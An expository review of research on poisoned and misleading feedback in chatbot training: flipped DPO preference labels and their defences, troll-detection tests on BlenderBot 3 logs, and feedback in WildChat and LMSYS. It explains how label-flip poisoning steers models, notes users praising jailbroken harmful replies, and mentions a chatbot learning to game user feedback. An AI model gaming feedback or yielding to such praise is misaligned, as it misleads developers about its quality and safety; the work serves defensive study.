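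The improvement is large, but the attackers in this rerun had reworded their abuse to beat toxicity classifiers, not Optimus. Cheruvu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how Optimus worked, on a chatbot built from Meta's Llama 2. The researchers wanted to keep the toxic reply rate at or below 13.1%, the rate after fine-tuning on clean data. The rate was 7.9% when attackers targeted the classifier, but 17.3% when they targeted the replacement replies.

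Another experiment tested how much Optimus depends on its classifier by making the classifier miss 85% of one kind of toxicity at a time. Optimus roughly met the goal for biased opinions and for replies that ignored signs of distress. For replies that agreed with a toxic remark, the most common kind in the test, the rate was 46%. So Optimus tolerates a poor classifier much better than a filter does, but not if the classifier misses the kind of toxicity that attackers use most.

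### Flipped preference labels

For preference training, an annotator sees a prompt with two replies and picks the better one. An attacker can flip such a label, so that the worse reply counts as the winner. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on these pairs directly, without a reward model. For each pair, it minimises the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

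Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ is the other one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen reference model gives to it, $\beta$ is a scaling factor, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the model gives the better reply twice the probability that the reference does, and the worse reply half. The expression in brackets is then log 4, $\sigma$ gives 0.8, and the loss is 0.22. If an attacker flips the label, $\sigma$ gives 0.2 and the loss rises to 1.61, so training pushes the model to undo what it had correctly learned.

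Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed how many flips an attacker needs to steer a model towards a chosen behaviour. They used a simplified model that scores each reply by a weighted sum of fixed features. In this model, a flip changes the push from that pair by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far, and the size of the change is at most $2\beta$. The number of flips $|F|$ therefore has a lower limit:

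$$|F| \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

where $\lVert g^\dagger \rVert$ measures how strongly the honest labels pull the model away from the attacker's target. The more a target conflicts with the honest labels, the more flips it takes.

The attacker in this analysis knows the whole dataset and can flip any label in it. A chatbot user has much less power and can only rate the replies they receive. But in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, a lone user still implanted invented facts and false financial news in a model and biased it towards writing insecure code.

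In a second study, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) compared plain DPO with nine defences. They took 160,000 preference pairs derived from Reddit and flipped 30% of the labels in one of three ways: at random, on the pairs where a flip could influence training most, or to steer the model towards a chosen target. The table gives the results for four of the defences. The score is the distance between the trained model's choices and those of a model trained by plain DPO on the original labels, so lower is better.

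| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Most influential pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise correction | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Wasserstein DPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

A different defence performs best against each attack, and noise correction goes from best to worst. Across all nine defences, Kendall's tau between the rankings for random and targeted flips is −0.83, close to a complete reversal. The data, the model and the number of flipped labels are the same in both cases.

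Noise correction fails because of the assumption that makes it work. It replaces the loss for each pair with

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(\text{given label}) - \epsilon\,\ell(\text{opposite label})}{1-2\epsilon}$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss and $\epsilon$ is the flip rate. With $\epsilon$ at 0.3, this is 1.75 times the loss for the given label minus 0.75 times the loss for the opposite one. If flips are random, 70% of pairs have the right label and 30% the wrong one. The expected weight on the right label is then 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1, and the weight on the wrong label is 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0. The errors cancel exactly. But if an attacker chooses which labels to flip, they no longer cancel, and every chosen label still enters the calculation with 1.75 times its normal weight.

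Trimming, one of the defences Yang and colleagues designed, has the opposite strengths. It discards the 48,000 pairs where a flip could do the most damage, without estimating which labels are wrong. The attack on the most influential pairs selects them by the same formula, so trimming removes every flipped label. The remaining distance of 0.018 comes only from training on less data. Against targeted flips, trimming removes only 42% of the flipped pairs along with many good ones, and does worse than plain DPO.

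Wasserstein DPO, designed for changes in who gives the preferences, scores about 0.10 whatever the attacker does, which makes it the best of the nine against targeted flips. But with no attack, it ends up further from the clean model than plain DPO does with 30% random flips. Yang and colleagues describe the 30% rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. They also tested smaller attacks, on this and two other datasets, and found that a defence could then do more damage than it prevented.

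These experiments used a small model on top of fixed text features, and the score measured closeness to another model rather than the quality of replies. They also treated the original Reddit preferences as correct, although these presumably include some careless and malicious choices. So the exact numbers probably won't carry over to a large chatbot. The reversal is easier to believe, because the formulas explain why it happens.

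Another way to deal with an unknown attacker is to prove a limit on the damage any attacker could do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops such guarantees for attackers who adapt during training, and applies them to a simple reward model trained on HelpSteer, a public dataset of helpfulness ratings. Yang and colleagues prove a limit for trimming that holds for any choice of flips up to a known number. Such a guarantee is useful to a cautious developer, but it doesn't identify the best defence against a particular attacker, as Yang and colleagues note of theirs.

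Researchers can also test robust training without planting attackers. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on part of a set of human preferences, used it to label the rest, and gave more weight to the labels it was confident about. A larger model trained this way with 30% of the human labels scored better on a separate reward model than one trained by plain DPO on all of them. This suggests that ordinary human preference data contain enough errors or ambiguous cases for reweighting to help. But each setting was run only once, and the people who gave the preferences weren't trying to mislead anyone. If trolls had supplied the human labels that the small model learned from, it could have become confident in their errors.

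### The assumptions that decide the winner

The most important assumption a defence makes is whether wrong labels follow a pattern. Latent class analysis fails when trolls answer at random, while noise correction needs random errors and fails when somebody chooses them. Developers who expect careless users should therefore want different defences from those who expect an organised campaign, even if both expect the same share of wrong labels.

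Results also depend on whether the attacker has adapted to the defence. Researchers who propose a defence tend to include an attack that it handles well, as with trimming and the most influential pairs. Yang and colleagues were unusually thorough and also reported attacks that beat their methods. A benchmark with only one of their attacks would have produced a clear winner without showing that the result depended on which attack was chosen.

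The defender's knowledge also affects the ranking. Yang and colleagues gave noise correction the exact flip rate and trimming the exact number of flips, but no developer knows these values for real users. When they set trimming for 48,000 flips and the data had none, the resulting model's distance from the clean model rose from 0 to 0.018. With a version that reduces the weight of suspect pairs instead of deleting them, the distance reached only 0.007.

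Wrongly assuming that flips are random does much more harm than wrongly assuming that they are targeted. At the 30% rate, noise correction improves the distance score by 0.031 over plain DPO if the flips are random, but worsens it by 0.790 if they are targeted. Assuming the flips are one or the other, noise correction is the better choice on average only if the developer is more than 96% sure that they are random. This treats the distance score as a measure of harm, which is crude, but the gap is so large that a better measure would probably still favour plain DPO when the developer is unsure.

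Real users probably fit neither extreme. They don't choose labels at random, and they can't search a whole dataset for the most damaging ones. Someone who praises a chatbot for breaking its own safety rules, as in a case Liu and colleagues found in real logs, may simply be pleased with the answer. Such errors are biased in one direction but unplanned, and none of the three preference attacks resembles them.

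The experiments also don't show whether judging messages by who wrote them helps. Weeks and colleagues attacked at the level of conversations and didn't model individual users, and Yang and colleagues compared defences that work on individual pairs. Only Ilagan gave each simulated user a record of several labels, but he compared latent class analysis with majority vote, not with the per-user defences from SafetyMix.

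## Two tests on the deployment logs of BlenderBot 3

Researchers at Meta have twice tested defences from SafetyMix on the logs of BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and could search the internet and remember past conversations. Meta opened it to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-down they could choose a reason, such as "off topic".

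In the first test, Ju and colleagues measured how well two defences found bad messages. In the second, Xu, Ju and colleagues trained a model on users' ratings with and without a per-user defence (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023). Judging users helped in both tests, but the gain in the second was much smaller than on SafetyMix. Neither study tried the combined method, which had done best on the benchmark against standard trolls.

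### The first test: finding bad messages

Ju and colleagues showed each of 527 user messages from 81 conversations to three crowdworkers and asked, "Is the last message a good response?" They then compared the precision and recall of a per-example defence and a per-user defence at finding the bad messages. In their abstract, they report "similar results" to the benchmark, where user-based methods were the main success.

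The test differed from SafetyMix in several ways:

- The users had not labelled anything. The defences had to find bad messages, whereas on SafetyMix they had to find wrong labels.
- A ready-made safety classifier scored the messages, so there was no cross-validation.
- Nobody trained a new classifier on the cleaned data, so the test has no error rate to compare with the benchmark's.
- Only two of the six defences took part.
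- The crowdworkers judged whether a message was a good response, which is a different question from whether its author was a troll.

Ju and colleagues consider gaslight trolls the closest type to this setting, presumably because a chatbot that imitates its users treats every message as a good example, much as a gaslight troll marks every insult as safe. But gaslight trolls were the ones that defeated every per-user defence on SafetyMix. So the result on the logs resembles the benchmark's general finding but conflicts with its finding for gaslight trolls.

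The ready-made classifier probably explains the conflict. On SafetyMix, the classifiers that scored the gaslight trolls had learned from other gaslight trolls. A classifier trained earlier on trusted labels doesn't have this weakness. The first test is therefore evidence that pooling what is known about a user helps, but hardly any evidence about the procedure that SafetyMix evaluates. It also suggests that a developer worried about gaslight trolls could score users with an outside classifier.

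Pooling also makes sense on these logs because users who sent BlenderBot 3 one unsafe message tended to send more. An obvious insult from a user is therefore a reason to distrust that user's ambiguous messages too.

### Bad responses and bad users

A safety classifier is designed to detect offensive messages, but people write bad responses for many other reasons. Xu and colleagues later had crowdworkers judge 7,172 user messages from the public deployment, again taking the majority vote of three people per message. The table shows the results separately for "adversarial" conversations, in which the deployed safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages, and "standard" ones.

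| Verdict on users' messages | All | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 66.3% | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Inappropriate | 10.3% | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Ignores the chatbot's last message | 10.7% | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Nonsensical | 5.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Off topic | 4.6% | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| Repetitive | 2.4% | 1.8% | 3.5% |

About 31% of the bad messages were bad because they were inappropriate. If the same was true of the 527 messages in the first test, a flawless detector of offensive messages would have had a recall of only about 31%.

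A per-user defence can do better than that without recognising abuse any better, because abusive users also write more of the other kinds of bad message. Leaving aside the inappropriate messages, 31.5% of all user messages in adversarial conversations were bad, compared with 19.8% in standard ones. A filter that discarded every user message in the adversarial conversations would catch about 48% of all the bad messages, but nearly half of the messages it discarded would be good.

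So the per-user defence may have won the first test partly because rude people also tend to ignore the question. That link is useful to a developer whose chatbot will imitate its users, but less useful to one who wants to know which ratings to trust, since a person can be rude to a chatbot and still rate its replies correctly.

The sample was also small. If a third of the 527 messages were bad, each recall figure rests on about 177 messages and has a standard error of nearly four percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger, because messages from the same conversation resemble each other and there were only 81 conversations. With only two defences, their order would also match the benchmark's half the time by chance. Even on SafetyMix, better detection did not result in a better classifier.

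The messages may not be typical of BlenderBot 3. Ju and colleagues submitted their paper on 5 August 2022, the day the chatbot opened to the public, so they probably collected the messages during an earlier trial. Xu and colleagues mention a small trial before the launch, which Meta promoted with advertising. They report far fewer adversarial conversations in the trial than after the launch.

### The second test: training on users' ratings

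The second test comes much closer to SafetyMix, because it trained a model on labels from users. Xu and colleagues had 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the first three and a half months of the public deployment, and used 84% of them (about 79,000) to train a reward model to sort messages into good and bad. They tested it on messages on which three crowdworkers all agreed.

The defence used cross-validation to predict each rating and removed all ratings from any user who disagreed with the predictions too often. This is very close to per-user removal on SafetyMix, except that it counts a user's disagreements, while the benchmark's version averages the doubts.

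The table shows the results for a classifier with 400 million parameters. The last column gives its accuracy at telling safe messages from unsafe ones in the standard collection by Dinan and colleagues. The helpers' messages in SafetyMix also come from that collection.

| Training data | Accuracy on good and bad | Accuracy on safe and unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings after per-user removal | 82.0% | 79.7% |
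| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and cleaned ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |

On the deployment logs, the defence lowered the error rate on good and bad messages from 19.3% to 18.0%, a reduction of about 7%. On SafetyMix, per-user removal lowered it from 31% to 23%, a reduction of about 26%. The defence still helped on the deployment logs, but the gain was about a quarter as large as on SafetyMix in relative terms and about a sixth as large in percentage points.

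The two can also be compared by how much of the damage the defence repaired. On SafetyMix, per-user removal closed 35% of the gap between ordinary training and training without the bad data. On BlenderBot 3, it closed 16% of the gap between training on users' ratings and training on crowdworkers' labels. This comparison is rougher because the crowdworkers labelled different messages from the ones users rated. Users could rate only the chatbot's replies, while about 31% of the messages that crowdworkers labelled were the users' own. If the test set had the same mixture, the model trained on crowdworkers' labels had an advantage because it had seen both kinds of message.

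The cleaned ratings did not help with safety. Removing suspect users raised accuracy on safe and unsafe messages by only 0.3 points, and adding the cleaned ratings to the crowdworkers' labels lowered it by 2.8 points. This isn't surprising, since only about 2% of the ratings were complaints about inappropriate replies. "Good" on BlenderBot 3 mostly meant relevant and coherent, so the second test, like the first, measured something other than what SafetyMix measures.

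### How certain is the gain?

Xu and colleagues report no error bars, but we can estimate them. They set aside for testing 8% of the 22,928 messages that crowdworkers had labelled, or about 1,834, and counted only those on which all three crowdworkers agreed. A gain of 1.3 points is therefore at most 24 messages, or 12 if the crowdworkers were unanimous on half of the set.

Both models judged the same messages, so the uncertainty in the gain depends on how often their verdicts differed, which isn't known. Suppose they differed on a tenth of the messages. The standard error is then about 0.7 points if all 1,834 messages counted, and 1.0 if half of them did. The gain of 1.3 points is between one and two standard errors, so it is probably real but could be chance. If only half the messages counted, the upper end of the 95% range is a gain of about 3.3 points, or 17% of the errors, which is still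 well short of the 26% on SafetyMix.

Xu and colleagues also trained the reward model on increasing numbers of crowdworkers' labels. More labels should make it steadily better, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.0% when they went from 15,450 labels to 17,381. Random variation between runs can evidently move a result by about half a point, which is less than the defence's gain of 1.3 points but more than the gain of 0.4 from adding cleaned ratings to the crowdworkers' labels.

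The reported results may make the defence look slightly better than it is. The figures of 80.7% and 88.8% appear in one table as test results and in another as validation results. If Xu and colleagues used the same messages to choose how much disagreement to tolerate from a user and to measure the outcome, they would tend to pick a threshold that happened to do well on those messages.

### A small number of good labels did as well

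The results for different numbers of crowdworkers' labels also show how much the defence helps in practice. They are a reward model's validation accuracies with and without about 80,000 users' ratings.

| Messages labelled by crowdworkers | Without users' ratings | With users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,931 | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| 3,862 | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| 5,793 | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| 7,724 | 87.1% | 87.0% |
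| 19,312 | 88.8% | 88.9% |

The model reached 82.5% when trained on 1,931 messages labelled by crowdworkers and no user ratings, slightly better than the 82.0% it reached with tens of thousands of cleaned ratings. Three crowdworkers judged each message, so the labels required about 5,800 judgements. A developer needs some trusted labels anyway to find out whether a defence works, and these figures suggest that training on those labels may help more than using the defence.

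Users' ratings raise accuracy by about one to one and a half points when there are fewer than 6,000 trusted labels, and by almost nothing when there are more. Cleaning the ratings also makes little difference at that point. With the full set of crowdworkers' labels, accuracy was 88.9% with what appear to be uncleaned ratings and 89.2% with cleaned ones. The paper's standard reward model also learned from existing collections of safe and unsafe messages. The paper lists the users' ratings for this model without the word "denoised", so Meta may have left the defence out of the reward model it went on to use.

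Users' ratings can still be useful. A company with a specialised product might not have crowdworkers who can judge the answers, and users may know best whether a reply helped them. But BlenderBot 3 mostly made small talk, which crowdworkers can judge well.

### Who gave the wrong ratings?

The logs certainly contained trolls. Xu and colleagues classed 60,128 of 227,637 conversations (26%) as adversarial, using a threshold of 5% flagged messages that they call relatively arbitrary. The share rises to 42% with a threshold of 2% and 47% with a threshold of 1%. The average conversation had about 23 messages. At 5%, a conversation of that length needs two flagged messages to count as adversarial, but at 1% a single one is enough for almost any conversation.

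Adversarial conversations here are ones with a lot of toxic language, but SafetyMix is about people who give wrong labels. To find out whether toxic language and wrong labels go together, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge replies that users had already rated. The next table shows how often the crowdworkers agreed with the user, that is, called a reply good after a thumbs-up or bad, for any reason, after a thumbs-down.

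| User's rating | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 45.6% | 51.8% |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 28.9% | 34.1% |

Users in adversarial conversations were surprisingly close to other users in reliability. They were less reliable when they liked a reply or called it inappropriate, but for the other three reasons they agreed with the crowdworkers more often than other users did. Some of these differences reflect the chatbot's behaviour, since it gave more bad replies in adversarial conversations (22.8% against 14.5% in other conversations). Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations may be genuine.

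When each row is weighted by how common its rating was, crowdworkers agreed with about 72% of ratings in standard conversations and 67% in adversarial ones. This gap of about five points compares with 80 between helpers and standard trolls on SafetyMix, so a per-user defence had a much weaker signal to use in the logs.

A small share of trolls could produce the five-point gap. Suppose the groups differ only in that some people in adversarial conversations, the trolls, reverse 80% of the ratings they would honestly have given. Crowdworkers would agree with trolls about 37% of the time, so trolls would need to supply only about 12% of the ratings in adversarial conversations to produce the gap. Those conversations produced about a fifth of all ratings, so trolls would supply between 2% and 3% of the total. On SafetyMix, they supply half. The 2–3% estimate is crude, and it would miss any troll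 who chatted politely and then gave false ratings, because the safety classifier would have put that conversation in the standard group. Still, SafetyMix seems to have a far higher share of trolls than this deployment did.

### Plenty of noise, but a different kind

Few liars does not mean few errors. Crowdworkers disagreed with about 30% of all ratings, which isn't so far from the 40% of labels that are wrong when half of SafetyMix's users are standard trolls. The main difference lies in which labels are wrong. The paper's counts give roughly this transition matrix for rated replies, with good before bad in the rows and thumbs-up before thumbs-down in the columns:

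$$T \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.63 & 0.37 \\ 0.16 & 0.84 \end{pmatrix}$$

In that SafetyMix mixture, each kind of error has a probability of 0.4. On BlenderBot 3, users gave a thumbs-down to 37% of the rated replies that crowdworkers thought were good, but a thumbs-up to only 16% of those that crowdworkers thought were bad. About half of all thumbs-down ratings went to replies that crowdworkers also thought were bad.

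Many of these disagreements must be sincere. Xu and colleagues take the high rates as a sign that people find conversation hard to judge. A user who asked about the band Queen and got a fluent answer about the British monarchy would call the answer off topic, while a crowdworker might think it was a good reply. Measured against the crowdworker's judgment, the user's honest rating would count as an error.

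### Too few ratings per person

A second reason for the small gain is that most people rarely rate anything. Only 19% of conversations contained any rating, and those had two or three on average, which works out to about half a rating per conversation overall. In SafetyMix, every user supplies about ten labels.

Some people had several conversations and so could have left more ratings, but many would have left only one or two. Judging a user by a single rating is the same as judging the message. With two ratings, the result still depends mostly on luck. If an honest user's ratings disagree with the model's predictions 30% of the time, 9% of honest users with two ratings will disagree on both and look like consistent liars. With ten ratings, fewer than one in 100,000 would disagree on all of them.

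The size of the training set may matter as well. SafetyMix has 200 training messages, and a model can't learn much from so few when 80 of them are wrong. With 79,000 ratings, errors that point in different directions largely cancel out, so even ordinary training does fairly well and leaves less for a defence to repair. Xu and colleagues changed all these things at once, along with the task and the model, so their results can't show how much of the shortfall each one explains. The lack of a sharp divide between honest and dishonest raters seems to me the most important explanation only in that it would persist however much data Meta collected, whereas short records would grow longer with time.

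### The filter in the finished chatbot

Xu and colleagues also used a different per-user defence when they built BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3. For the full-size model, they used the reward model and an updated safety classifier to label logged replies as good or bad, then trained the model to make the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely. Following Ju and colleagues, they discarded the good examples from users who had sent unsafe messages.

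BlenderBot 3x was clearly better than its predecessor, BlenderBot 3. On prompts from 213 conversations with safe contexts, crowdworkers called 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Over 957 live conversations, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its replies, up from 2.12%, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, down from 1.63%.

Xu and colleagues did not train a version without the filter, so we don't know how much it helped, if at all. They made several other changes at the same time, including three rounds of training on the model's own replies and hand-written rules to catch repetition and missing punctuation.

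Their experiments with a smaller, three-billion-parameter model give some idea of how much label quality affects the chatbot itself. They scored the model's replies from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with replies written by experts.

| Source of the good and bad labels | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.52 |
| Users' ratings, used directly | 15.22 |
| Reward model trained on users' ratings | 16.78 |
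| Standard reward model | 17.48 |

Using users' ratings directly made the chatbot worse, but using a reward model trained on them made it slightly better. The reward model could have helped by smoothing out individual errors or by labelling the many replies that nobody rated. Training a reward model may therefore provide some of the protection that a developer would want from a defence. The standard reward model was nearly seven points more accurate than the one trained on raw ratings, but added only 0.7 to the chatbot's score. A defence that makes the reward model 1.3 points more accurate would probably improve the chatbot too little to notice.

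Filtering out users also discards good data. The code that Xu and colleagues released includes a strict filter that keeps a conversation only if the user never triggered a safety classifier. The split at the 1% threshold gives a rough idea of what such a filter would discard, although it used a different classifier. Conversations above that threshold contained 65% of all user messages. Crowdworkers judged 55% of the user messages and 79% of the chatbot's replies in those conversations to be good, so most of what a very strict filter removes would be worth keeping.

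### A better safety classifier, on the logs at least

In the second study, Xu and colleagues used crowdworkers' labels from the deployment to retrain the safety classifier that screened BlenderBot 3's replies. The classifier's F1 score for spotting unsafe messages from the deployment rose from 51.4 to 98.4.

Much of this jump comes from how the test messages reached the logs. During the deployment, the old classifier replaced any reply it recognised as unsafe with a stock response. The unsafe replies left in the logs were the ones it had missed, so it was bound to score badly on them. Xu and colleagues point this out. A fair comparison would need replies sampled before the classifier screened them.

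The retrained classifier scored about the same as the old one on three older test sets, but on another, the adversarial collection by Dinan and colleagues, its score fell from 86.2 to 78.7. SafetyMix takes its gaslight trolls' messages from this collection, so learning from real users made the classifier worse at recognising the kind of insult that these trolls submit. That suggests real users' messages differ considerably from the trolls', and a defence that copes with one kind may not cope with the other. Since the retrained classifier also learned from the adversarial collection, the drop could be partly due to how much weight each dataset got in training.

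### Would another deployment give the same answer?

The logs of one chatbot are a narrow basis for conclusions about real users in general. Even for BlenderBot 3, Xu and colleagues found that many people came after the launch to talk about divisive politics, Facebook, Meta and its chief executive, topics that had been much rarer in the trial. They attribute part of the difference to coverage in the news and on social media.

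The design of the service can also affect how users behave. In LIGHT, an earlier game in which people chatted with a model while playing a character, users received a score for good role-playing, and most of them behaved well. Xu and colleagues also found that giving BlenderBot a friendly cartoon face could encourage friendlier conversations. If a news story or a cartoon face can change the number of trolls, it can presumably also change the value of a defence. The people in the data had agreed to share their conversations for research and could opt out of sharing any particular one. Trolls may have been more or less willing than others to share theirs.

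No one seems to have since published a direct comparison of several defences on the same deployment logs, though a company could have run one privately. *Learning to love diligent trolls* criticised per-user removal in 2023 but tested its alternative on simulated users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) comes closer because it used data from real users. It trained a reward model on their yes-or-no feedback, used that model to train a chatbot, and found significantly more positive feedback in live tests. It reports that the chatbot can learn to game the feedback, and proposes constraining the chatbot's training as a remedy. This is a different problem from trolling, in which users mislead the model.

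The combined method thus remains untested on real feedback. On SafetyMix it cut the error rate by 61% against standard trolls, more than twice the reduction from per-user removal, and it may well beat per-user removal on the logs too. Meta has released the data needed for such a test, including over 353,000 conversations, more than 155,000 pieces of feedback and crowdworkers' verdicts on about 23,000 messages. A per-user defence can run on the public version only if that version still shows which ratings came from the same person.

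## Feedback observed in chatbots deployed since 2023

Few people who used BlenderBot 3 pressed its rating buttons. Users of later chatbots give much of their feedback in their next message, by thanking the chatbot, complaining or asking again, and two public collections now hold about a million such conversations each. Researchers can use logs like these to see how common misleading feedback is and what form it takes, and they can see what harm it does from a failed update. But to find out which defence would have won, they would have to train a model with each defence on the same logs and score the results against gold labels.

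### How often users give feedback

Liu and colleagues studied both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat comes from a service that offered free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for the conversation logs, so its users mostly wanted something done. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Its conversations are shorter than WildChat's and include more edge cases and badly defined tasks.

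They counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something missing from the reply. Praise counted as positive. They then labelled the follow-up messages in 108 conversations by hand. When two of them labelled the same conversations, their agreement on whether a message was positive, negative or neither had a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

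In the 34 hand-labelled WildChat conversations, 165 of 179 follow-up messages (92%) contained feedback. Other counts for WildChat are far lower: about 38% in the figures from Jin and colleagues, excluding opening requests, and 18% in *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-ups. Much of the difference comes from the length of the conversations and the definition of feedback. The 34 conversations had about six user messages each, while WildChat conversations average 2.5 turns overall, and people complain more as a conversation gets longer. Peng and colleagues also classed relevant follow-up questions as neutral, whereas Liu and colleagues count a request for missing detail as a complaint.

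The studies agree that positive feedback is rare. In the sample from Peng and colleagues, 17% of follow-ups were negative and 1% were positive. This is a problem for defences that require both kinds of label from a user, such as Ilagan's latent class analysis. If every user gave negative and positive feedback in that 17:1 ratio, 84% of those with three pieces of feedback would have given only negative feedback. SafetyMix's helpers label everything they submit, so their feedback is rarely this one-sided.

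### Errors in reading the feedback

Typed reactions, unlike a thumbs-down, need interpretation, and at this scale a language model has to do it. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. It did worst on praise, where only 26% of the messages it classed as positive actually were.

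These figures are rough. The reported accuracy is 42% for separating feedback from everything else and 55% for the harder task of also separating praise from complaints. Accuracy can't be higher on the harder task if both scores cover the same messages and labels, because every correct answer to the harder task is also a correct answer to the easier one.

Better models still label the same user reactions differently. Kongsilp used a 32-billion-parameter model to relabel reactions that Peng and colleagues had classed as clearly positive or negative. It labelled about half of them unclear, and its positive or negative labels matched the originals 81% of the time. A small model trained on the original labels classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as fully positive, with over 90% confidence.

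In these logs, a label can be wrong even when the user was honest and clear, whereas on a benchmark with planted labellers, a label is wrong because the simulated user got it wrong. The errors in the logs probably cluster by person. For example, a user with a dry sense of humour would be misread repeatedly, and a per-user defence could easily mistake them for a troll.

### Praise for jailbreaks, complaints about refusals

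Replies that users praise are often answers to poor prompts. Liu and colleagues had a model score prompts for specificity from 0 to 1. In LMSYS, random prompts averaged 0.31, prompts followed by complaints 0.22, and prompts followed by praise 0.12. In WildChat, the averages were 0.24, 0.24 and 0.17. They detected praise automatically, so they must have counted many messages as praise that weren't, and the true differences may be larger.

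Reading the praised LMSYS conversations showed that many users were trying to jailbreak the chatbot, meaning to talk it into breaking its own safety rules. They praised one harmful reply to encourage the next. The paper gives no count of these users, but in both collections the prompts before praise were slightly more toxic than random ones.

Used as a label, this praise resembles the feedback of SafetyMix's safe troll, who marks every unsafe message as safe. But the motive is different, because the user wants something from the current conversation and may not care what the next version of the chatbot learns. Unlike a safe troll, the same user may also give good feedback on a recipe an hour later, and per-user removal would discard that feedback too.

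Peng and colleagues also found the reverse error, in which users complained when a chatbot rightly refused a request. This can't be common, though rare errors can still do a lot of damage. In the samples that Liu and colleagues examined, refusals made up around 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and they were no more frequent before complaints than before praise.

### When training on the feedback helped

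Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, Vicuna and Mistral, in several ways. The simplest method made praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. The others trained the models to imitate new answers from GPT-4o-mini, which responded either to random prompts or to prompts that had drawn complaints. In one version, GPT-4o-mini also received the complaint.

The table gives the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions that people wrote as a test, and WildBench has longer and harder questions from real users. Higher scores are better, but the two tests use different scales.

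| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as labels | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers, criticised prompts | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

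Most of the improvement comes from imitating a stronger model, since training on new answers to random prompts already gives much of it. The feedback's contribution is the difference from that random-prompt row. Using the complaint raised both models' scores on MT-Bench and lowered them on WildBench. For Vicuna, Kendall's tau between the two tests' rankings of the four training methods is −0.33, although some of the gaps are small enough to be chance. The best way to use the feedback therefore depends on the test, even with the same logs and model.

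Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions are already precise, and that a model trained to infer unstated wishes follows precise instructions less closely. In another of their experiments, which fits this explanation, a reward model compared answers that used the complaint with fresh answers from the model that wrote them. It rated the former higher 44% of the time when the complaint was in its input, but only 9% of the time when it was not. An answer tailored to one person's objection looks poor to anyone who hasn't read the objection, which would include an annotator who supplies gold labels from the first request alone.

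### Two cleaning steps, compared on real conversations

Peng and colleagues come closest to a comparison of defences on recent logs. They trained a reward model on 186,000 reactions from WildChat after cleaning the labels in two steps. First, to recover hidden praise, they relabelled neutral messages as positive if they were close in topic and time to a positive one. Then they used a language model to identify complaints about justified refusals and corrected those labels, which changed only 572 of them.

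They then retrained a four-billion-parameter version without one or both steps. The table shows how often each version preferred the better of two replies on RM-Bench, a standard test for reward models. The last two columns cover sensitive requests, where the better reply is a refusal, and normal requests, where it is a helpful answer.

| Cleaning steps | Chat | Maths | Code | Should refuse | Should help |
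|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77.0% | 74.5% | 64.8% | 39.7% | 95.5% |
| Recovered praise only | 80.0% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Refusal check only | 77.3% | 73.6% | 65.5% | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Both | 79.3% | 75.6% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 72.0% |

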